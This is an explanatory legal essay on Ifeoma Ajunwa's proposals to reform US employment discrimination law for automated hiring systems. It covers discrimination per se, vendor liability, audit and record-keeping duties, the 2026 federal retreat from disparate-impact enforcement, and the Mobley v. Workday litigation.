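# Ifeoma Ajunwa's proposals for reforming employment law for AI systems

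## What gap in employment law does Ajunwa want to close?

Ifeoma Ajunwa is an American law professor who studies how employers use software to hire, monitor and evaluate workers. Since 2017, Ajunwa has proposed changes to US employment law, most of them aimed at automated hiring systems, the software that collects, screens, scores or ranks job applications. The proposals center on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Ajunwa argues that applicants rejected by software for a discriminatory reason often cannot find out, and could not prove it in court if they did.

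Ajunwa taught at Cornell University and then at the University of North Carolina, as founding director of a research program on AI decision-making, before moving to Emory University. Ajunwa has argued for reform before Congress, in *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2020), and before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, in *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2023). The title of the book *The Quantified Worker* (2023) is Ajunwa's term for an employee whose fit, productivity and health an employer measures in minute detail.

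The main proposals are these:

- In 2017, in *Limitless Worker Surveillance*, written with Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, Ajunwa proposed two federal statutes, one to keep employers' surveillance out of places and activities unrelated to work and the other to protect employees' health and genetic data.
- In 2020, in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa proposed discrimination per se, a third kind of Title VII claim under which an egregious practice shifts the burden of proof (the duty to prove a disputed point) to the employer.
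- The same article discussed liability for vendors, the companies that make or sell the software, and a right of applicants to see the information that the software consulted about them.
- In 2021, in *The Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring*, Ajunwa argued that an employer's duty not to discriminate includes a duty to audit its hiring software, and that the software should keep records of attempted as well as completed applications.
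- In 2023 Ajunwa asked the EEOC to build auditing software of its own, an idea from the article *Automated Governance*, and called for a ban on automated video interviews that analyze faces for emotion.

### The two claims that exist

A rejected applicant can sue under Title VII on either of two theories. One is disparate treatment, which requires proof that the employer discriminated on purpose. Few employers put that motive in writing, so most plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. They first show that they were qualified and that the employer turned them down and kept looking. The employer then states a lawful reason, and the plaintiffs have to persuade the court that this reason is a pretext. The burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiffs throughout. In her 2023 testimony, Ajunwa describes this as a hunt for a "smoking gun", which overstates the rule, since circumstantial evidence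 can be enough. Software makes intent harder to prove because a system can learn to disfavor a group without anyone at the company intending it.

Disparate impact needs no proof of motive. It covers a neutral-looking practice that screens out a protected group and that business necessity does not justify. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements shut out Black workers disproportionately and neither had a significant relation to doing the job well. Congress wrote the claim into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law, sets out the order of proof:

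1. The applicant has to show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that an equally effective practice with less impact exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose a hiring system marks down applicants who live far from the workplace, and in one city this rule rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants. The applicants prove the difference in rejection rates and show that the distance rule causes it. The employer responds with data showing that people with long commutes quit sooner. The applicants reply that asking about travel arrangements would predict quitting just as well and reject fewer Black candidates.

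An applicant's case is weakest at the first step. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that raw workforce statistics are not enough and that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice behind a disparity. In 1991 Congress overrode the part of the decision that made plaintiffs disprove the employer's business justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific cause. An outsider can hardly tell which of a system's many variables caused the disparity. The 1991 statute lets plaintiffs treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated, which may help them challenge opaque software. But they still need statistics that show a disparity, and Ajunwa argues that courts have been so inconsistent about which statistics count that the burden has become unreasonably high.

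### Four problems with automated hiring

Employers had a practical reason to automate hiring. Ajunwa told Congress that once applications moved online in the late 1990s, job posts that used to draw 20 applications could draw hundreds of résumés within minutes. In an informal survey by Ajunwa and her co-author Daniel Greene, all of the top twenty private employers on the Fortune 500 list used automated hiring. In her 2020 testimony, Ajunwa names four problems with these systems, each of which affects what an applicant could prove.

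One problem is that a hiring system can reject people without keeping a record of them. Ajunwa and Greene tried to apply for a part-time job at a major retailer and found that the form would not go through unless the applicant declared unlimited availability. Someone who had to collect children from school would have stopped there, and Ajunwa says most such systems keep no record of the failed attempt. Missing records distort the statistics that a disparate-impact claim depends on. Suppose 100 women and 100 men start a form, the availability question stops 40 of the women and 10 of the men, and the employer interviews half of those who finish. The stored data would show a 50% interview rate for both groups, although the employer interviewed 30% of the women who started and 45% of the men.

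Another problem is the proxy variable, a neutral-looking piece of data that closely tracks a protected trait. Ajunwa's favorite example comes from a lawyer who audited a hiring system. The two variables the system treated as most relevant were the first name Jared, which is common among white men, and having played lacrosse in high school, a sport mostly found at well-funded schools in affluent, often white neighborhoods. The story is secondhand and the company is unnamed, so it is more useful for explaining how proxies work than for estimating how common they are.

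Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a better-documented case. According to the 2018 Reuters report that Ajunwa relies on, Amazon engineers in Edinburgh built 500 computer models that picked out about 50,000 key terms from past candidates' résumés and then searched the web for people to recommend. Within a year the engineers noticed that the system favored men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out candidates from two women-only colleges. Ajunwa writes that this probably happened because the engineers had trained the models mostly on men's résumés.

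Graduation year can also serve as a proxy for age. One older man could not complete an online application because the drop-down menu for the year of college graduation did not go back far enough. (The 2020 testimony places this man in Illinois, the 2023 testimony in Massachusetts.) The Attorney General of Illinois investigated and found several hiring platforms with features that discouraged older applicants. Title VII does not cover age; a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, protects people aged 40 or older. A new claim added to Title VII alone would therefore not have helped this applicant.

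Ajunwa also blames intellectual property law. A vendor can treat its model and its variables as trade secrets, which prevents applicants and outside researchers from checking them. In a lawsuit, a judge can order disclosure under conditions of confidentiality. The secrecy does more harm before a lawsuit, when a rejected applicant is trying to work out whether they have grounds to sue.

The last problem is that applicants have little control over what data a hiring platform captures about them or where the data go next. Ajunwa warns that some classes of applicant could be "algorithmically blackballed", refused by one employer after another. The testimony presents this as a risk, and there is less evidence for it than for the other three problems.

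### Deference to employers and "cultural fit"

Ajunwa's central claim in her 2020 article is that bias enters hiring "in large part" through an American legal tradition of deference to employers, above all through their freedom to hire for something as vague as "cultural fit". She rejects the view that this bias is a set of engineering faults to be repaired with better data and better models.

By default, American employment law lets an employer reject an applicant for any reason that no statute forbids. The employer need not write down what it is looking for, or show that it matters to the job, unless somebody first proves a disparity. A manager can hire for cultural fit without spelling out what that means, but if a company buys software to do the same thing, somebody has to turn the preference into variables, and the obvious source is the existing staff. Ajunwa and Greene studied 135 archival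 texts on hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006 and found that manuals from one vendor, Unicru, encouraged customers to "clone your best people". If the best people are mostly white men, the software will look for traits common among white men. On this account, the software is doing what the employer asked it to do, and the law allowed the employer to ask for it.

This is also why Ajunwa is unimpressed by systems that simply leave out race and sex. According to the article, much of the legal writing on technology has focused on whether a system uses a forbidden variable. Employment lawyers now tend to ask whether its decisions keep a protected group at a disadvantage. A tool with no field for sex would pass the first test but fail the second if it penalized the word "women's".

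The Amazon case only partly supports the argument. The immediate fault was technical, and engineers found it without a lawsuit. But they were free not to look, and the public learned of the tool from a news agency. Ajunwa's claim explains why such faults can go unexamined better than it explains where they all come from.

There is a reasonable case for automated hiring, since human recruiters are also biased and leave even less evidence. Employers often say that they automate to remove prejudice from hiring, and software at least applies the same rules to everyone and can be tested on thousands of cases. Ajunwa concedes much of this, mostly in footnotes. In the article, Ajunwa notes that Amazon's tool revealed a gender disparity "in concrete numbers", which discrimination law could then have addressed, whereas the subtler sidelining of women by colleagues is hard to document. In the 2020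 testimony, Ajunwa went further, accepting that automated hiring "with the proper governance" could be a boon to the goals of anti-discrimination law. The employer surveys quoted in the testimony do not establish whether automated hiring is fairer. In one, 72% of human resources leaders said that recruiting technology helped them reach high-quality candidates, but this measures their satisfaction and does not show who was screened out.

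### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Ajunwa addressed her 2023 proposals to a commission that wanted to use disparate impact against biased software. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, who chaired the commission at the time, still calls traditional civil rights law one of the few tools available until Congress passes something new. The federal government has turned against disparate impact since 2023. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, whose aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

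A president cannot repeal a statute by order, but can direct the agencies that enforce it. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), signed on June 4, cites the order and commits the agency to remove disparate impact from its investigations as far as possible and not to start or continue any lawsuit that relies on it. The agency's stated reasons are that intentional discrimination is more egregious and that its resources are short, with over 80,000 charges arriving in an average year. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected. Kotagal pointed to the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases they can contain, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

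Five days after the plan, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested. It concludes that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven lost in the Supreme Court for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates had outscored the others. The concern is serious, and an employer that tests its software by race and then adjusts it faces a version of it. But the opinion's proposed remedy is drastic. Selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to identify the specific cause from their first pleading, which applicants who cannot see inside the software could seldom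 do.

None of this binds the courts. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes employment lawyer Christopher Patrick, who says private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. But they will have less help from the government. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports, required since 1966, in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have directly exposed a biased screening tool. In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

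The retreat affects Ajunwa's agenda most through the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by showing evidence that it relates to job performance. In 2023 Ajunwa asked the EEOC to announce that the Guidelines govern the variables in hiring software. The June 2026 opinion describes the Guidelines as unlawful but still in effect. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, this change has limited practical impact on private employers.

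The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in July, lists this among ten regulatory actions the agency intends to pursue in the coming year. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines", evidently these, has gone to the White House for review. In early December 2026, the rescission still appears to be pending. On June 24, 2026, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews agency rules, extended its separate approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements without change until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). Rescission would not change the three-step test, which is in the statute. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) says that under Title VII the agency can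 make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so even a sympathetic commission could not have created Ajunwa's third claim by regulation, which would take Congress or the courts.

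## Who would answer for a biased hiring tool, and who would have to prove it?

Under either existing Title VII claim, an applicant who has neither statistics nor proof of motive loses. Ajunwa proposes a third claim, discrimination per se, under which the applicant could point to a sufficiently bad hiring practice, and the employer would lose unless it could show that the practice was non-discriminatory.

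### The model in tort law

The idea comes from negligence per se, a rule in tort law. A person suing for negligence normally has to show that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been. If the defendant broke a safety statute, the plaintiff does not have to show this, because the violation is itself a breach of duty. Ajunwa starts from *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), in which a Minnesota drugstore clerk sold a customer poison without the warning label that state law required. The customer swallowed it and died. The court saw no serious doubt about liability, because the legislature had required the label to prevent this kind of harm.

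Ajunwa also draws on cases about landlords. In an Ohio case, a tenant slipped on ice outside the back door, near a leaking faucet she had already reported. The landlord argued that she knew as much about the danger as he did. The court disagreed, because a landlord is likely to have "superior knowledge" of problems specific to the property. Ajunwa applies the phrase to companies that use their own custom-built hiring software, because nobody else can see the system or its results and find out that it is biased.

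### Two ways to shift the burden

An applicant could shift the burden of proof by persuading a court that a practice is "so egregious as to amount to discrimination per se". Ajunwa's example is the use of proxy variables that harm or could harm a protected group. Including potential harm would let an applicant sue without statistics. Ajunwa sets no test for what counts as egregious and leaves the courts to develop one case by case.

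A court could also presume that an employer intended to discriminate if the employer willfully neglected to audit its hiring system and correct unlawful bias. The employer would then have to rebut that presumption. In the body of the article, the presumption applies only if a law requires audits, but the abstract omits this condition.

The condition matters because negligence per se depends on a statute that sets a specific duty, like the duty to label poison. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate but does not require them to test their software. The tort analogy therefore fits an employer that skipped a legally required audit much better than one that engaged in an egregious practice where no statute sets a specific duty. A finding of intent would also let the applicant seek compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII allows only for intentional discrimination.

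### One biased tool under each claim

The hiring tool that favored the name Jared and high school lacrosse did not lead to a lawsuit. Mark Girouard, the employment lawyer who told the story, said his client decided not to use the tool, because it would have been hard to argue that either factor mattered to the job. Suppose another employer had used it, and it had rejected a qualified woman who had never played lacrosse.

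| Claim | What the applicant has to prove | What the employer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | The employer rejected her because of her sex | A lawful reason, such as a low score, which she then has to expose as a pretext |
| Disparate impact | The tool, or a specific part of it, selects women at a lower rate than men | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
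| Discrimination per se (egregious practice) | The tool rewards the name Jared, and this is egregious | The practice is non-discriminatory |
| Discrimination per se (failure to audit) | The law required an audit, and the employer willfully neglected to audit the tool and correct it | Evidence that rebuts the presumption of intent |

Her disparate-treatment claim would probably fail, since nobody at the company chose the name Jared as a criterion. Even evidence of open prejudice may not be enough to win. Ajunwa cites *Natay v. Murray School District* (2005), in which a principal told a Native American teacher that she was "racially, culturally, and socially out of place". The teacher lost because a superintendent had made the final decision not to renew her contract, and she could not show that he had merely rubber-stamped the principal's prejudice. An employer could make a similar argument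 if a recruiter made the final decision after seeing a biased score.

Disparate impact is hard to prove here, even though the criterion is absurd. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and five of the men are called Jared. If the tool advances all five and treats everyone else alike, it raises the men's selection rate by at most one percentage point, which is very weak statistical evidence. A preference for lacrosse players would affect more people, but how many would depend on where the applicants had gone to school. Discrimination per se would let the applicant proceed without measuring the difference in selection rates.

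The applicant might still lose under the version that Ajunwa proposed in her 2023 testimony to the EEOC. Under that version, the applicant points to a feature of an automated system that "seems egregiously discriminatory", and the employer has to show with audit statistics that the feature has no disparate impact. If the Jared preference moved the selection rate by one point or less, the employer could probably do so. A different proposal in the 2020 article would address the problem more directly by requiring every criterion in hiring software to be of some use in judging whether a person can do the job.

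The 2023 wording is better in other respects. The 2020 article covers hiring practices generally and does not specify what evidence would satisfy a court, whereas the testimony explains how employers can win. It also gives them a reason to audit even where no law requires it, because an employer that had never tested its system would have no evidence to defend itself with. But Ajunwa does not address business necessity in the testimony. In 2020 she reassured readers that employers would still find that defense relatively easy to establish. If an employer's only defense is to show that no disparity exists, it could lose over a requirement that the job really needs. Ajunwa probably did not intend this, but a statute or a court would have to settle whether the business necessity defense still applies.

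### Objections to the doctrine

Ajunwa raises two objections to the doctrine herself, in the article and in her 2020 testimony to Congress. One is that nobody knows when it would apply. She agrees that courts would have to work this out, and replies that the same is true of any new doctrine and that lawyers still argue over the old ones. That is a fair answer to a legal theorist, but it is less help to an employer deciding whether to buy a particular tool, since the first few defendants would learn what the standard is by losing their cases.

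The other objection is that the doctrine would place too heavy a burden on employers. Ajunwa answers that employers automate hiring to save money and already have to supervise their human hiring managers. In the article she adds that the burden is no heavier than it is with a human intermediary. This is reasonable about supervision but wrong about the burden of proof. An employer does not currently have to prove that its human managers are unbiased, but under discrimination per se it could have to prove this about its software.

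It is also unclear who could adopt the doctrine. The EEOC cannot create the claim by regulation. At most, it could have recommended the doctrine to judges, who now have less reason to follow its advice. The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* forbids courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as HR Dive notes in its coverage of a lawsuit over hiring software. The 2026 commission would be very unlikely to make the recommendation anyway.

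Courts have more freedom to change the law, at least in principle, because disparate impact began with a court ruling. But since 1991 the statute has required the person complaining of a disparate impact to prove it, so a judge who moved that burden to the employer would contradict the text. The failure-to-audit version would be easier to adopt. Courts already infer intent from circumstantial evidence, and a judge could count an employer's disregard of a legal duty to audit as such evidence.

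Even if a court is willing to apply the doctrine, applicants have to know about a feature before they can call it egregious, and Ajunwa designed the doctrine for applicants who cannot see inside the software. An applicant can see a drop-down menu that stops at a certain graduation year, or a question that demands unlimited availability. But the preference for applicants named Jared was discovered only because a customer audited the tool. In a lawsuit, the two sides exchange this kind of evidence after the complaint is filed, so the egregious-practice version would help most with discrimination visible on the application form.

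No court appears to have adopted the doctrine, and few writers discuss it by name. One who does is Hilligoss, who wrote about it as a student at Harvard Law School. Hilligoss thinks it would help plaintiffs get a "foot in the courtroom door" by making them less dependent on the employer for evidence, provided they know software analyzed their application.

Ajunwa builds on two other proposals that would require less of the courts. Stephanie Bornstein's theory of reckless discrimination would treat an employer as intending to discriminate if it knew the risks of implicit bias, had evidence that bias might be affecting its decisions and did nothing. Bornstein bases her argument partly on hiring algorithms as a cheap way to prevent bias, so Ajunwa is applying the theory to one of its own proposed remedies. An employer that read the Jared audit and used the tool anyway would be reckless. An employer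 that never commissioned an audit could say it had no evidence of bias, but Ajunwa's audit duty would remove that excuse.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue that once an applicant has proved a disparate impact, the employer should have to defend itself by showing that its model's scores explain job performance and do not merely correlate with it. An employer could not defend a model that favors applicants named Jared under this rule. The applicant would still have to prove the disparity without help, which is the step Ajunwa most wants to ease. But a court could adopt the rule by interpreting "business necessity", a phrase already in the statute, so it is more likely to become law than discrimination per se.

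### When the employer bought the tool

Ajunwa's point about the employer's superior knowledge holds for what she calls "bespoke" systems, which are built to the employer's specifications. With "off-the-shelf" software, the vendor is likely to know more about the model than the employer does. She concedes that the two kinds of system might need different analyses of intent and liability, but considers the difference less important than the general lack of regulation. In her view, the employer remains responsible either way, as it would for a human hiring manager.

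Vendors would also have duties. Ajunwa starts from the legal scholar Jack Balkin's concept of an information fiduciary, a company that must not use the information people entrust to it in ways that harm them. Balkin compares this to the relationship between doctor and patient. Ajunwa finds this too kind to hiring platforms, which dictate what data applicants hand over and how employers see them. She turns instead to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who described brokers who bring two parties together and brokers who profit from keeping them apart. She adds the *tertius bifrons*, or "two-faced third", a broker that appears to serve both sides while working for itself and one of them. Only employers can have the platform customized. In *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*, Ajunwa adds that the ease of applying online lulls job seekers into thinking the platform is working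 for them.

Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that information fiduciaries are an adequate answer to the power of online platforms. They argue that the concept does not address market dominance or business models built on pervasive surveillance, and that it encourages complacency about stronger regulation. Ajunwa replies that the concept is useful for hiring platforms, as one check among several, and that no single scholar has the whole solution. She does not try to refute their argument about platforms in general.

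Ajunwa also wants audits and a new Title VII claim, which addresses the worry about complacency but doesn't explain what the duty would require. Ajunwa writes that a platform breaches the duty by brokering applicants' information in ways inconsistent with their best interests. But employers pay for these systems to reject people, and a rejection is rarely in the applicant's best interests. A workable duty would have to be narrower, perhaps covering discrimination and the misuse of data. In a later essay, Ajunwa is more cautious, calling only for a legal examination of how the makers of these systems could share some liability.

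### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of vendor liability so far, Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against the software vendor Workday, rests on a different theory. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

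In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's case against Workday continue because Workday may be an agent of the employers that use its software. Title VII's definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of an employer. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance to an interview. She saw no reason to treat delegating this work to software differently from delegating it to a person.

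Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and its customers do not know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool was doing. Lin wrote that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. She also rejected the suggestion that the court wait for Congress, because Congress had already put the word "agent" in the statute.

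Lin rejected two of Mobley's other theories. She held that he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an "employment agency", a term for businesses that find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, according to the legal research service Midpage. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's attempt to hold Workday directly liable, two years before the agency turned against disparate impact.

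Ajunwa would hold a vendor liable because it owes a duty to the applicant, while Lin reasons that a vendor can be liable because it does the employer's work. Ajunwa's description of a broker that looks neutral but serves the employer arguably supports Lin's theory better than her own. Lin's ruling also complicates Ajunwa's claim that applicants need a new doctrine to have their cases heard. Mobley could not see inside the software, but Lin accepted the late-night rejections as a plausible sign of automated decisions and let the case proceed.

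In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age-discrimination claim as a collective action, so other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she treated Workday's alleged use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a unified policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, could be answered with common evidence. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is lenient and that courts examine certification more closely after the parties have exchanged evidence.

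Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability there does not depend on its customers' liability.

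The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to proceed as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the company's filings, Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

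That last comparison proves little either way. Employers made roughly one offer for every 13 applications submitted through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, according to figures in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Most applicants would therefore expect a rejection with or without the features. Comparing selection rates by age or race would be far more informative.

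Workday's filings show why such a comparison is difficult. The company says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data obtained from the litigation contain no ages. Missing data like this hurts whichever side has the burden of proof, which is the applicants under present law and would be the defendant under a rule like discrimination per se. Ajunwa's doctrine would not apply here as she wrote it, because she proposed it for Title VII claims against employers and this is an age claim against a vendor. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

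### Rewriting the definition of an employment agency

Lin's reading of "agent" does not bind other courts, but Congress could settle the question for all of them. *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (LeRoy, 2025) proposes adding a few words to Title VII's definition of an employment agency so that it includes "any person who uses 'artificial intelligence'", and borrowing a broad definition of AI from an existing statute. Employment agencies have been liable under Title VII for decades, so courts could apply familiar case law, and Congress would not have to write rules for a technology that keeps changing.

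LeRoy illustrates the problem with a sample report from a vendor called Highmatch. The report gives an applicant for a caregiving job an overall rating of 86, although the five component scores average about 73. Unequal weights or hidden factors might explain the difference, but an employer could not tell from the report. LeRoy acknowledges that this does not prove discrimination, and that there is not yet "pervasive nor convincing evidence" that AI causes hiring discrimination. He defends the amendment as a precaution.

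LeRoy's wording needs work because it is meant to cover software providers, but a vendor could argue that it only makes the AI and the employer uses it. The label "employment agency" may also be a poor fit. As Lin explained in *Mobley*, Title VII restricts employment agencies mainly in how they refer candidates, while an employer's agent is subject to the rules on hiring itself. LeRoy would not change the order of proof, so an applicant suing a vendor for disparate impact would still have to demonstrate the disparity first.

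## What would employers have to audit, and which records would they have to keep?

An applicant who has to prove a disparity needs figures on who applied and who got through, and usually only the employer or its vendor can produce them. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, Ajunwa (2021) would require employers to collect and check those figures. She proposes regular internal and external audits, and rules on what hiring software must record. She calls auditing an imperative because she thinks anti-discrimination law already obliges employers to take care.

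### Where the duty comes from

Kim (2017) argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the law allows employers to audit their software for bias. Ajunwa goes further, arguing that the spirit of the law requires them to. She relies on scholars who find a duty of care in employment discrimination law, like the duty in negligence. David Oppenheimer argued that much discrimination comes from unconscious bias, which a search for intent will miss, and that employers should be liable for failing to prevent it. Richard Thompson Ford argued that employers already have a duty to avoid decisions that undermine social equality, although the law leaves it largely undefined. Ajunwa defines this duty for companies that let software screen applicants, which have to check what the software does.

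Harassment law gives this some support. Under EEOC rules, an employer can be responsible for harassment by an outsider if it knew or should have known about it and did not act. In *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), a hospital employee complained that an independent contractor was sexually harassing her, and the hospital did nothing. The court held that the employer's handling of the inequality mattered, not its origin. A vendor's biased tool is similar, since an outsider causes the harm and the employer can stop it. But the hospital had received a complaint, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to make one. Ajunwa therefore has to extend the duty from acting on complaints to testing software that nobody has complained about.

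### Audits inside and outside the company

Ajunwa models internal audits on banking, where guidance calls for internal auditors to be independent of daily operations and report directly to an audit committee of outside directors. In hiring, the department that bought a tool would not be the one to evaluate it. Large employers would regularly check their hiring outcomes for disparate impact. They would also check whether the tool's predictions are accurate, because a model can pick up chance patterns in its training data that do not hold for real applicants. Ajunwa expects employers to benefit too, since an audit might identify rejected candidates who went on to excel at another company, or show that few qualified minority candidates were applying.

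Ajunwa offers two versions of the external audit. In one, the EEOC would audit and certify each hiring platform before any employer could lawfully use it. In the other, a private body would certify platforms, much as LEED certifies green buildings. Teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would inspect the algorithms periodically and promise to keep trade secrets confidential. Employers that passed could display a Fair Automated Hiring Mark in their job advertisements. The idea for the mark comes from Ian Ayres and Jennifer Brown, who designed one for employers that promise not to discriminate by sexual orientation.

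Ajunwa wants external audits to be compulsory, but her argument for a private certifier assumes that employers choose to take part. Because the relationship is voluntary, she says, employers have less reason to capture the certifier, and the mark will show applicants which employers are serious about diversity. If the law required every employer to earn the mark, it would no longer distinguish between them, and employers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. But employers with the worst tools could ignore a voluntary mark. A compulsory minimum audit, with a voluntary mark for employers who exceed it, would avoid the problem, but Ajunwa does not separate the two.

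Ajunwa acknowledges the risk of capture. A private certifier is paid by the companies it certifies and could end up approving them without real scrutiny. She relies mainly on applicants and whistleblowers to expose undeserved certifications. A public agency can change direction after an election, as she illustrates with the EEOC's 2017 suspension of an Obama-era rule on reporting pay by race and gender. The agency's retreat from disparate impact since 2025 is much stronger evidence of this risk.

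But by 2023, Ajunwa was relying more heavily on the EEOC. In her testimony, she told the agency that internal audits were "not enough" and asked it to require external ones, which it could conduct itself or leave to vendors it had certified. It could also use its own auditing software, perhaps developed with the Federal Trade Commission, either as a service to employers or in investigations. She proposed overseeing this software through an advisory council of technologists and social scientists, consultation with affected groups, and review by Congress. But the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact, so it has little use for these tools. Its limited rule-making power under Title VII probably did not let it order audits either, though it could have covered her proposed rules on records.

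### Records of people who never finish the form

Ajunwa faulted the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal audit bill, for having no provisions on record-keeping. Under her proposal, hiring software would have to keep data on unsuccessful applicants, including people who started a form but could not submit it. It would also have to collect demographic information, such as age, race and gender, from every applicant on an electronic version of the "tear-off sheet", a page that employers removed from paper applications before the person making the hiring decision saw them. The software would likewise hide the answers until after the decision.

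Many online forms already ask such questions, but applicants can decline to answer. Ajunwa would require them to answer. Employers would have to delete the data permanently after a set period, whose length she does not specify. They would face steep penalties for selling the data or using it in ways applicants had not agreed to.

Counting abandoned application forms can affect whether a gap in selection rates is evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Under this US agency rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is such evidence. Suppose 200 women and 200 men start a form that requires unlimited availability.

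| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the form | 200 | 200 | |
| Finish the form | 120 | 180 | |
| Advance to an interview | 30 | 45 | |
| Share of finishers who advance | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Share of starters who advance | 15% | 22.5% | 0.67 |

The ratio is well below the 0.8 threshold when it includes everyone who starts the form, and six more women would have to advance to reach the threshold. An auditor who received only the completed forms would find no gap.

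For this to work, the tear-off sheet has to come at the start of the form, because otherwise nobody would know the sex of the people who gave up at the availability question. The software should also record where each person stopped, since people abandon forms for many reasons and a plaintiff would have to tie the gap to that question. A court would then have to accept that people who never submitted an application belong in the statistics.

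Existing federal law does little to preserve records of abandoned applications. eCFR's *Preservation of records made or kept* requires employers to preserve personnel records for one year after the record is made or the personnel action is taken, whichever is later. The regulation covers records "made or kept", and its examples include application forms "submitted by applicants". An employer has no record of an abandoned form to preserve unless the software saves a draft. The employer arguably has to keep a saved draft even though the applicant never submitted it, because the list of examples is not exhaustive.

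### Which criteria an employer could use

A hiring tool can select groups at equal rates and still use a criterion that makes no sense. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, give the example of a tool that judges trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video interview. Auditing such a tool for group disparities cannot fix it, because the science behind it is unsound.

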